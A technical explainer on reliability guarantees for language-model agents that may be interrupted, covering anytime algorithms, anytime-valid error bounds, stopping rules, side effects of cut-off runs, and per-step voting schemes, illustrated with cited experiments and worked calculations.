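# Reliability guarantees for language model agents that may be stopped at any time

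## Three meanings of stopping safely at any time

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task through a sequence of reasoning steps and tool calls, such as searching the web, editing files or running code. The work often ends before the agent has finished because a deadline passes, the money for the task runs out, or the user presses stop. The agent may also stop early under a rule that treats its current answer as good enough. In either case, the user is left with an answer that may be wrong, and perhaps with files or database records that the agent had begun to change.

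Computer scientists call a procedure "anytime" if it can return an answer whenever someone stops it. Statisticians use the same word for an error bound that holds whenever someone stops collecting data. Neither meaning covers the condition of the outside systems the agent was working on, though a user who hears that an agent is safe to stop at any time will probably assume that those systems will be safe too.

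### A program that looks finished

Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, ran an agent on short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. Problem Mbpp/74 requires a function that checks whether a list of words follows a pattern. The list red, green, green follows the pattern a, b, b because the words repeat where the letters repeat. The agent used a small open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, to write ten programs one after another. After each program, the system ran 30 tests and recorded the share that passed. Cho and Sun withheld another 70 tests during the attempt and used them afterwards to determine which programs were correct.

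A run is one attempt of this kind, from the prompt to the point where it ends. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the attempt a "trial" and the record of it a "transcript" or "trajectory".) A verifier is a test suite, program or model that scores an agent's steps or answers and may be wrong. Here, the verifier is the 30 visible tests. The budget is the limit on what the run may consume, in this case ten programs of at most 240 tokens each. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Other systems measure the budget in tool calls or minutes.

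None of the ten programs for Mbpp/74 was correct, but the visible score was 0.967 (29 of 30 tests) at every step. A developer who watched only the score would have thought the program was nearly finished the whole time.

### Interruptions and stopping rules

An interruption is a stop imposed from outside. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, studied models that reason at length before they answer, and there are ordinary reasons to cut such a model short: on one set of programming problems, an open model took more than six minutes per problem on average. Wu and colleagues stress that the cutoff comes from the user or the environment, often unpredictably. A model that knows its budget from the start can at least pace itself. (Some authors also use "interruption" for a change of instructions in the middle of a run, as *When Users Change Their Mind*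 (2026) does for agents that navigate websites. There the run continues, which is a different problem.)

A stopping rule, by contrast, determines from the evidence so far whether to stop now. "Stop at the first program that scores at least 0.95" is a stopping rule, and on Mbpp/74 it would have ended the run at the first step with a wrong program. The moment when such a rule ends the run is called a stopping time. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, give the defining condition that at each moment we know whether the rule calls for stopping or continuing. "Stop at the highest-scoring of the ten programs" fails this condition because at step four, we don't know whether a later program will score higher.

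The distinction matters because the stopping rule can affect which programs are returned. A random deadline stops the agent whether or not its current program is correct, but under a rule that waits for a high score, each wrong program is another chance for the verifier to pass one by mistake. Suppose a verifier passes a wrong program 5% of the time, and its errors at different steps are independent. If the program is wrong at each of ten steps, the chance of at least one mistaken pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

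Interruptions can also depend on the output or the task. A user who presses stop because the output looks good is applying a stopping rule of their own. Hard tasks exhaust budgets more often than easy ones, so runs that end at the budget limit will tend to have worse answers than the average across all runs.

### Answers, error bounds and side effects

In computer science, an "anytime" algorithm can return a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it, and is expected to return a better one if given more time. This is the older sense of the term in this setting, and Wu and colleagues cite 1988 work on planning by Dean and Boddy. Newton's method for square roots is an example, because each round yields a usable estimate and further rounds bring it closer to the true root. A coding agent can imitate this with little extra work by saving the program with the highest visible score so far. It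 then always has a program to return, and that program's visible score can never fall. However, this does not guarantee that the saved program will be correct more often. On Mbpp/74, it would have been wrong at all ten steps, and the procedure does not estimate how often that happens.

The second property is a numerical bound on errors that is anytime-valid, meaning it holds whatever stopping time is used. Cho and Sun's system releases a program only when an e-process, a running measure of evidence, has grown past a fixed threshold. If that doesn't happen within the budget, the system abstains, meaning it ends the run without giving an answer. On Mbpp/74, with a permitted error probability of 10%, it correctly abstained, which left the user with no program.

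This second property can therefore hold where the first fails completely. For example, a system that never releases anything satisfies every bound on wrong releases. If a user interrupts Cho and Sun's system at step four, before any release, and takes the current program anyway, that program has no guarantee, because the bound covers only what the system releases.

The third property is that outside systems end up in an acceptable state. Mbpp/74 poses no risk here, since the function only compares two lists. But suppose the function is in a company's shared code and a second file calls it. The agent writes a correct version under a new name and must then update the second file. If the agent is stopped between the two edits, the function is correct but the application is broken. This can happen even when the agent has a good answer to return and a bound on wrong releases has held throughout.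 Conversely, if the agent works in a private copy of the code that disappears when the run stops, the company's systems are always fine, but the user may have paid for nothing.

Evaluators have begun to measure this third property separately. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability to its list of reliability dimensions for systems that act on external environments. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves harm out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

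### What a guarantee has to specify

Statements about error rates are easy to misread. Their meaning depends on which event's probability they limit, what that probability is taken over, which stopping points they cover, and which assumptions they require.

Much of the confusion begins with which event counts as an error. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim assumed true until there is enough evidence against it. For Cho and Sun, the null hypothesis is that the task is infeasible, meaning that this combination of model and verifier cannot reliably solve it. Releasing a program rejects that hypothesis, so the error is a false release, in which the system releases a program for a task it cannot reliably solve.

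*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the run will end in a correct answer, because its goal is to abandon hopeless runs early. The error it controls is a false alarm, which means stopping or flagging a run that would have succeeded. A 5% bound on either false alarms or false releases, where the system releases a wrong answer, does not limit the other error. Papers on reliable agents use both kinds of guarantee.

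What a user can expect from a guarantee depends on what its probability is taken over. Sadhuka and colleagues set their threshold from a calibration set, a collection of past runs with known outcomes. An unlucky collection yields a bad threshold, so their guarantee has two layers. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of past runs, the false-alarm rate on new runs is at most α. If α and δ are both 5%, up to one calibration set in twenty may produce a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 5%, and the user will not know whether theirs is one of them. Averaged over both layers, the false-alarm probability is at most α + δ, here 10%.

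Ordinary statistical tests and confidence intervals cover only a stopping point that the analyst fixed without looking at the data. Anytime-valid methods cover all stopping times, including those where the money ran out sooner than expected. For bounds on the probability of an error, they cover even more. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, explain a lemma, first stated in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), by which three statements are equivalent:

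- the probability of ever making an erroneous claim is at most α;
- the probability of an erroneous claim at any stopping time is at most α;
- the same holds at any moment whatever, even one that somebody picks afterwards.

So a reviewer may go back to step three of a finished run and ask what the evidence supported then, without invalidating the bound.

The assumptions usually concern how examples relate to one another. Two events are independent if learning the result of one does not change the probability of the other. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which holds if shuffling the order of the examples leaves their joint distribution unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example of drawing two numbers without replacement from a bag that holds a 0 and a 1. The first draw determines the second, so the draws are not independent, but "0 then 1"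 and "1 then 0" are equally likely, so they are exchangeable. *WATCH* (2025), a work on monitoring deployed AI systems, informally describes exchangeability as the data distribution not changing over time. Past tasks and the next task may satisfy this if the same users send the same sort of requests. Steps within a run generally do not, because an agent that revises its work bases its fourth program on what happened to the first three.

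### A success rate beside an error bound

Suppose one vendor reports that its agent succeeded in 95 of 100 tests, and another reports that false releases occur with probability at most 5% at any stopping time, if the assumptions hold. The first is an observed success rate and the second is a conditional bound on one kind of error, so the claims have almost nothing in common, even though both seem to describe an agent that is wrong one time in twenty.

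| | "Succeeded in 95 of 100 tests" | "False releases at most 5% at any stopping time" |
|---|---|---|
| Event | the grader accepts the final answer | the system releases an answer on an infeasible task |
| Probability taken over | nothing yet: it is a count of what happened | infeasible tasks and the chance variation in runs on them |
| Stopping points | the end of each run, under the budget used in the test | every stopping time |
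| Assumptions | none for the count; similar future tasks for a forecast | in Cho and Sun's case, a condition on verifier scores |

The count on the left is a fact, but using it as a forecast also requires assumptions. If the 100 tasks were independent draws from the tasks that users will bring, and the tester chose the number 100 in advance, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 89% to 98%. The count also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. The agent might solve 95 tasks every time and five never, or it might fail now and then on all of them. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times for 15 models and found low consistency across the models, with agents often failing a task they had the ability to solve on another attempt. The count applies to runs that someone stops halfway only if the tester stopped some runs halfway too.

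The bound on the right is a theorem that depends on an assumption about verifier scores. Cho and Sun compare each new score with a stored pool of scores from incorrect programs that did well on the visible tests. They assume that on an infeasible task, at every step and regardless of what came before, a high score is no more likely than in a random draw from that pool. If agents in deployment find better ways to fool the verifier, the assumption fails and the 5% bound is no longer guaranteed.

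Even when the assumption holds, the bound limits only how often the system releases programs on infeasible tasks, so fewer than 95% of released programs may be correct. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tasks are infeasible and the system releases an answer on half of the feasible ones. A 5% false-release rate then allows 45 releases on infeasible tasks in addition to the 50 on feasible ones, so nearly half of the released answers could be worthless. The bound also does not cover wrong answers on feasible tasks. In Cho and Sun's test at the 5% level, the system released programs on 110 of 148 feasible tasks, and the one program among them that was wrong does not count as a false release.

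The same test included 30 infeasible tasks, meaning that none of the ten programs for each task passed all the hidden tests. The system released nothing on any of them. This is encouraging, but zero errors in 30 tasks would not be surprising even if the true error rate were 9%. The test was large enough to expose a badly broken bound but too small to confirm a bound of 5%, for which the user still has to rely on the argument about verifier scores.

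## Does an agent's answer improve with more computation?

The theory of stopping early began with robots that had to act before they had finished computing. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. A partition hides part of the belt and the objects arrive irregularly, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for an object and sometimes almost none. A program that always needs ten seconds is useless when only eight are available. Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithms" for programs that can handle such varying time limits.

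### Performance profiles

A performance profile is a curve that plots the quality of a program's answer against its computing time. If chance affects the result, the curve gives the expected quality. Dean and Boddy sort profiles by shape. The answer of a "one-shot" program has zero quality until the program finishes and constant quality afterwards. The answer of a program with diminishing returns keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

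The robot can use profiles to decide how to divide its time. If another tenth of a second would raise the chance of classifying one object correctly from 60% to 70%, and a second object from 90% to 92%, the robot should spend the time on the first object, because its curve is steeper at that point. For profiles with diminishing returns, Dean and Boddy use this rule to build a schedule that can be made as close to optimal as desired by using small enough slices of time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the harder control problems that arise when a system consists of several anytime algorithms.

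Dean and Boddy explicitly assume that utility never falls as deliberation time grows. One can prove that further rounds of Newton's method help, but one has to measure whether more computation helps a language model.

### Converting a fixed-time procedure into an interruptible one

Some procedures, called contract algorithms, give better answers with more time but must be given their running time before they start. For example, a route planner might choose how many streets ahead to search based on the time available, and if someone stops it halfway, it may have no route at all. Interruptible algorithms don't need to be given their running time in advance.

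An interruptible algorithm can be turned into a contract algorithm by simply stopping it at the agreed time. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced a method for the reverse in the early 1990s. It runs the contract algorithm for 1 minute, then restarts it with contracts of 2, 4 and 8 minutes, always keeping the result of the last contract that finished. These contracts end at minutes 1, 3, 7 and 15.

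Suppose the user presses stop just before minute 15. The 8-minute contract has not finished, so the user loses nearly eight minutes of work and gets the result of the 4-minute contract, which ran for about 27% of the elapsed time.

The same calculation works for every later contract. A contract of 2ᵏ minutes ends at minute 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. The worst moment to stop is just before the next one ends, at minute 2ᵏ⁺² − 1, when the last completed contract is 2ᵏ minutes long and less than 4 × 2ᵏ minutes have passed. So from minute 1 onwards, the last completed contract is longer than a quarter of the elapsed time. If a contract of length t delivers quality Q(t), and Q never falls as t grows, a user who stops the system at time t gets at least Q(t/4). A computer four times as fast would make up for not knowing the stopping time in advance.

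Doubling the contract length each time is the best fixed schedule. If each contract is r times as long as the one before, the elapsed time in the worst case approaches r²/(r − 1) times the length of the last completed contract. This ratio is 4 for r = 2, and 4.5 for both r = 1.5 and r = 3. Zilberstein's *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* also covers the case where the system has statistical information about the deadline, which can change the best sequence.

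An agent told to finish in four minutes is something like a contract algorithm, and a developer could run it on doubling budgets in the same way. But language models follow such limits only loosely. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to reason within limits such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens and found only a modest correlation between the requested limit and the length of the reasoning. A hard cutoff would keep each contract on schedule, but some would then end without a result. The bound of Q(t/4) also requires that a longer contract never gives a worse answer.

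### Forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning

One can also stop a language model's reasoning at any point and ask for an answer. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut the reasoning at a token limit, then add an ellipsis, the marker that normally ends the reasoning, and the words "Final Answer". The model writes a short answer from the reasoning it has produced so far, with a separate 128 tokens reserved for that answer. In the earlier training setups that Qi and colleagues criticise, the model produced the reasoning and the answer together, and a run whose reasoning went over the limit counted as wrong.

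So a model can give some answer at any moment. Qi and colleagues also argue that the answers should improve with more reasoning, assuming a perfect summarizer, which is a model that always extracts the best answer its reasoning supports. The first 2,000 tokens of a run are still there after 4,000 tokens, so a perfect summarizer can do no worse with the longer text because it could ignore the addition. A real model, however, can choose the wrong one of several candidate answers in its reasoning.

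Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the model only for its answer at the end of the reasoning, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to have a good answer ready at 2,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues cut each training run at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, sampled four answers at each cutoff and checked them against the known solution. The model's reward was the sum

P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄,

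where rⱼ is the average score at cutoff j and Pⱼ is the assumed probability that the interruption comes there.

The method in their title, budget relative policy optimization, decides which tokens deserve credit for the reward. Each token's return is the part of the sum that comes after it, and the method compares this return with a baseline. Suppose the four cutoffs are equally likely and the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the model found the answer between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. The tokens in that stretch have a return of 3/4. The run's only earlier score was 0, so a baseline from the run's own past is 0 and these tokens get full credit. The tokens between 4,000 and 6,000 have a return of 1/2, but by then the run already had one good score. If each step back in time halves a score's weight, the baseline is 1/3 and the credit only 1/6. (Early in a run there is little past to go on, so the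 full method also uses the average return of other runs on the same question.)

Qi and colleagues tested this on a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five sets of mathematics problems. GRPO in the table is a standard reinforcement learning method that compares each run with other runs on the same question.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 cutoffs |
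|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| New method, reasoning rewarded equally at all four cutoffs | 52.5% | 46.0% |

Rewarding early answers barely reduced accuracy at the full budget, but it explains only part of the gain in average accuracy over the cutoffs. That average rose by 3.0 points from GRPO to the last row, and 1.9 of those points came from changes that helped even when the reasoning was rewarded only at the end. These figures are averages over many problems, so accuracy on a particular problem can still fall with more computation even when the average rises.

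### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Average accuracy can also fall as a model reasons for longer. Gema and colleagues asked models simple questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probability statements inserted. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When the distraction was snippets of Python code instead, accuracy fell to about 80%.

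In their written reasoning, the models often began with the irrelevant details, considered the simple answer, then went back to the details and got the question wrong. A perfect summarizer of this reasoning would have picked out the simple answer.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer without worked examples, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Giving the model a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected this.

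In other cases, accuracy rose with more reasoning or showed no clear trend. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with a larger reasoning budget on the questions with Python distractions. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, Claude Opus 4 first improved with a larger budget, then got worse, then recovered. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out failures, so the results show that accuracy can fall, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

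These results don't quite support stopping models early. In the experiments above, Gema and colleagues varied the budget in the instructions, so the short and long runs were separate runs with different instructions. They also sampled five responses to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. But a response may be long because the model's reasoning was already muddled, in which case cutting it short would yield a muddled answer sooner. Measuring the effect of an interruption requires cutting the same run at several points and forcing an answer at each, as Qi and colleagues do.

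Training can change how accuracy varies with the length of reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained audio model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, while the accuracy of a model trained with standard reinforcement learning fluctuated without clear benefit. After training that also rewarded the reasoning process and penalised overthinking, accuracy still peaked at a short length, reaching 77.1% with about 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

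Agents that use tools show the same pattern. In *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026) limited the number of searches and output tokens agents could use to answer questions that required several facts. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. On the Bamboogle question set, their full system scored 0.605 with two searches and 300 tokens but 0.558 with three searches and 500 tokens. Bamboogle is small, so some of this drop could be chance. Middle budgets also scored higher than the highest budget on a second question set, and Fang and colleagues suggest that redundant searches and a noisier choice of final answer caused the declines.

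### Keeping the best answer so far

If a program can measure the quality of its answers, it can save the best one so far and return that, even if later answers are worse. A route planner can add up the length of each route and keep the shortest, so its result never gets worse. An agent usually has only a verifier's score, and on Mbpp/74 that score was high although every program was wrong. A verifier can also score a wrong answer above a right one, in which case the agent discards the right one.

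A model's rating of its own work is especially doubtful. In *Spend Less, Reason Better*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) let a search agent explore several lines of inquiry and had the same model rate each one. Models tend to be overconfident about the state of their work, so Li and colleagues asked the model to rate how much the latest step had added.

Their agent picks which line to continue with a probability proportional to its value raised to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget that remains. If two lines have values 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the higher-valued one two times in three when the whole budget is left. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and it picks that line 94% of the time. This is sensible if the values are accurate, but the agent relies on them most when it has the least budget left to recover from an error.

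Fang and colleagues instead put a limit on the damage that replacing an answer may do. Let R be the quality of an answer on a scale from 0 to 1. They define the harm of a replacement as

max{0, R(old answer) − R(new answer)},

which is zero if the new answer is at least as good. They then require the expected harm to stay below an allowance ρ.

This is stricter than requiring improvement on average. Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a revision corrects five wrong answers but makes two right ones wrong. Accuracy rises to 63%, but the average harm is 2/100, or 0.02, so this way of revising would not be allowed if the limit were 0.01.

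The allowance also limits how far expected quality can fall, which is a weaker guarantee than a quality curve that never falls. Each replacement changes the quality by its gain minus its harm, so one replacement can lower expected quality by at most ρ. Ten replacements with an allowance of 0.01 each can lower it by at most 0.10. A developer who wants a limit for the whole run therefore has to divide one total allowance among the replacements.

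Nobody can compute the harm during a run, because that requires the correct answer, so Fang and colleagues' system uses fixed rules in place of the inequality. After the search ends, it may correct a "yes" to a "no", switch between two options named in the question, fix an answer of the wrong type, or complete a name that the evidence supports. It keeps the old answer if the link between two facts is still unresolved or if direct evidence is missing. On Bamboogle, these corrections raised F1 from 0.579 to 0.605 at the budget of two searches and 300 tokens. This is a net gain, so the corrections may also have made some answers worse. Whether the harm stays below a given ρ depends on how well the rules suit the questions, and checking this requires questions with known answers.

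### Holding back budget for the answer

An agent can also lose a good answer by running out of budget before it delivers it. Qi and colleagues prevent this by reserving 128 tokens, less than 2% of an 8,000-token budget. An agent's last step may need much more, for instance if it has to run tests or write a report. The agent can still make sure it always has budget for an answer by taking another step only if the amount already used, the most that step could use and the reserve for the answer together fit within the budget. This works if the system enforces the cap on each step and the reserve is large enough.

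Fang and colleagues use a softer version, in which a controller scores the possible next actions and subtracts a penalty from the scores for searching and for splitting up the question when little budget remains. Removing this penalty lowered average F1 over four question sets from 0.52 to 0.38. Removing any one of the controller's other three parts lowered it to about 0.40, so the penalty mattered only slightly more than each of the others.

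Li and colleagues prove that, with a large enough budget, their search reaches an answer with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number chosen in advance. The theorem does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could predict how many more resources they would need for a task, using five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They first let each agent work without a budget limit and recorded the resources it used. They then replayed the record up to each turn and asked the same model to either estimate a range for the remaining resource use or declare the task impossible. Asking afterwards kept the resources used for forecasting out of the task's total.

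| Setting | Task | Ranges that contained the true remaining cost (worst to best model) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | fix reported problems in software | 6.5% to 44.3% |
| Search-R1 | answer questions by repeated searching | 0% to 36.5% |
| Sokoban | push boxes onto targets in a puzzle | 8.8% to 46.4% |
| Warehouse | buy and allocate stock over 24 weeks | 17.3% to 50.2% |

These figures cover only achievable tasks, and even the best forecaster's predicted range missed the actual figure about half the time. For all 20 combinations of model and setting, actual resource use was above the predicted range more often than below it. Better performance on a task did not guarantee better forecasts. On Search-R1, Opus solved the most tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges.

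In runs that eventually failed, the models predicted success more than 70% of the time even after using 60% of the budget, and their forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at the first declaration of "impossible" would still save between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but would lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

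Training raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 25.5% to about 90% at predicting whether a Sokoban puzzle was achievable. Its ranges for the number of tokens still needed contained the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. With the same kind of training, the figure for costs in the warehouse task reached 78.5%. On Sokoban, ranges 1,000 tokens wide contained the true value more than 90% of the time, but they were little use for planning because the task's limit was 2,500 tokens. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score when forecasting on another.

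It is therefore safer for a developer to base the reserve on how much computation final steps have used in past runs, with a margin for steps that use more than usual. The agent shouldn't set the reserve itself, because its forecasts tend to be too low and the reserve would be too small.

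## What a run leaves behind when it is cut off

If an agent runs out of budget at step 300 of a 1,000-step task, the user gets no final answer but may still want the 300 finished steps so that another run can continue from there. Continuing only helps if those steps are correct. The user also needs to know what the agent has already changed in outside systems, which is a separate and in some ways harder problem.

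### How errors build up

Suppose each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake. Then 100 steps are all correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, the probability is about 0.004%.

Agents repair few of their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) used a judge model to examine runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks for multi-turn tool use. The judge found errors in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on the other. The agent later recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps.

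A constant error rate is also a simplification. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant error rate, it would have solved about 33% (0.758⁴) of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2%. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the shortfall to positively correlated errors, because an agent that forms a wrong hypothesis tends to stick with it. But correlation alone would raise the success rate, because when mistakes cluster in the same runs, more runs have none. The shortfall suggests that the error rate is higher in longer tasks.

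Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found a steeper drop in success rate when agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, calling a tool at each one. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links, 87% of the time with eight, and 13% with sixteen. If the error rate per link were constant, the result for eight links would imply 76% for sixteen. The task is artificial and the models are old, so the exact numbers matter less than the shape of the curve. Developers who extrapolate from short tests may greatly overestimate how often an agent will complete longer tasks.

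### Voting at every step

A system can make each step more reliable by asking the model for that step several times and accepting the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes. Voting at each step, rather than only on the final answer as many systems do, also makes the completed steps more reliable when a run is cut off.

To calculate the error rate, suppose the votes are independent, and each is right with probability p and otherwise goes to a single rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If the rival has w votes, the right answer has w + k, so the sequence has probability

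pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ.

Now swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the rival k ahead and has probability

pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ,

which is smaller by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ. This factor is the same for every such sequence, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win as the rival. One of them eventually wins, so the probability of a wrong result is

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

With p = 0.9 and k = 5, the error probability per step is 1/(1 + 9⁵), or about 1 in 59,000. By the union bound, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 steps is at most the sum of the error probabilities for each step, which is about 1.7%. This holds even if errors at different steps are related, as long as each step that starts from a correct state has an error probability of at most 1/(1 + 9⁵). Without voting, the same model would have almost no chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error.

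If the system saves its state after each vote, an interruption loses only the votes on the current step. The 1.7% bound applies wherever the run stops, because it limits the chance of an error anywhere in the 1,000 steps. A shorter prefix has a smaller bound, for example 0.17% for the first 100 steps, but only if the user fixed the stopping point in advance.

This takes an average of 6.25 votes per step. When p = 0.9, raising k by one divides the error by about nine, so a task nine times as long needs a margin only about one vote larger. However, a margin of k = 3 is too small to give any guarantee over 1,000 steps, because the error per step is 1 in 730 and the union bound is above 100%.

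### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of voting to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 moves, slightly more than a million. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually manage five or six disks, and beyond that their success rate drops to zero.

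The MAKER system calls the model separately for each move. Each prompt contains the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the next prompt. MAKER discards any response that is malformed or longer than 750 tokens, because about 10% of the long responses were wrong, compared with roughly 0.1% of the shorter ones.

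At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a two-vote margin would let through about one wrong move in a million. A three-vote margin (k = 3) lets through about one in a billion, so Meyerson and colleagues used that. They ran GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and it made every move correctly.

One perfect run is weak evidence about how often such runs succeed, but the million votes within it provide more evidence. After the third round of voting, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. The errors were not fully independent, though. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves, but Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they included long and malformed responses. Discarding those responses eliminated some of these moves.

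One move took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and some of the wrong responses mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top one. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues tried 10,000 random moves twice and found none that went wrong both times. But if errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1 in 1,000, this test would find 0.01 double errors on average, so it could only have detected a strong dependence between errors.

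Hanoi is a favourable case for voting. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes failures on a variant of the puzzle to small random errors that accumulate, the kind that voting can remove. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a few lines of code can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a known plan. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar approach to compute MD5, a standard checksum, through a long chain of dependent tool calls. It samples each basic operation repeatedly because one wrong bit would ruin the result.

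It is less clear how to split up ordinary agent work, such as a change to a large program. If each call covers many steps, the votes rarely agree. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step response is entirely right only 35% of the time, and the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose how to split the task and applied voting to the split as well. With enough votes, the system reached a 95% success rate on products of two six-digit numbers.

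### When voting fails

The 1.7% bound holds only if the task splits into separate steps, the votes are independent, and the right answer is more likely than its rival at every step. If the rival is more likely, voting raises the error rate. With p = 0.4 and k = 5, the vote picks the wrong answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for a single response.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces on a row of squares have to swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but from n = 12 it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. Voting helped a lot at n = 11 and much less at n = 12:

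| Method (o4-mini) | Solved at n = 11 (143 moves) | Solved at n = 12 (168 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% |
| Voting with a margin of three | 76% | 16% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% |

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move n times. If the responses disagree, the model writes out sequences of eight moves, some starting from the current position and some from the one before it, and LEAD chooses the disputed move by a vote across these sequences. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct itself. But if all n responses give the same wrong move, LEAD accepts it. The hard moves largely differed from model to model, so votes from several models might catch more of these errors.

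Shared errors limit how much voting can reduce the error rate, even when each voter is usually right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for votes that depend partly on a random factor common to all voters. If each voter is right 90% of the time and the common factor accounts for a quarter of the variance, adding voters cannot bring the error rate of a majority vote below about 0.5%, or about five wrong steps in 1,000.

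### Saving results that pass a check

If a verifier can check each step, a system can keep the first result that passes, without voting, and never has to repeat finished work. Suppose a task has two parts and a model solves each with probability 1/2. If the model attempts the whole task four times, the chance that at least one attempt gets both parts right is 68%. If the system can recognise and keep a correct part, four attempts at each part raise the chance of solving both to 88%.

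*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case where the check makes mistakes. The model proposes a result for the next step, starting from the last saved state. If the check accepts it, the system saves it and moves on. If the check rejects R proposals in a row, the run ends.

Suppose that from any correct state, the check rejects a proposal with probability at most ρ, and an accepted proposal is wrong with probability at most α. Then all N steps are completed correctly with probability at least

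[(1 − ρᴿ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

More retries make the run less likely to end early, but they don't make the accepted results more reliable. With α = 1%, the bound for 100 steps stays below 37% however large R is. Raising it further requires a better check or a better way of generating proposals. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps requires that fewer than about 1 in 1,950 accepted results be wrong.

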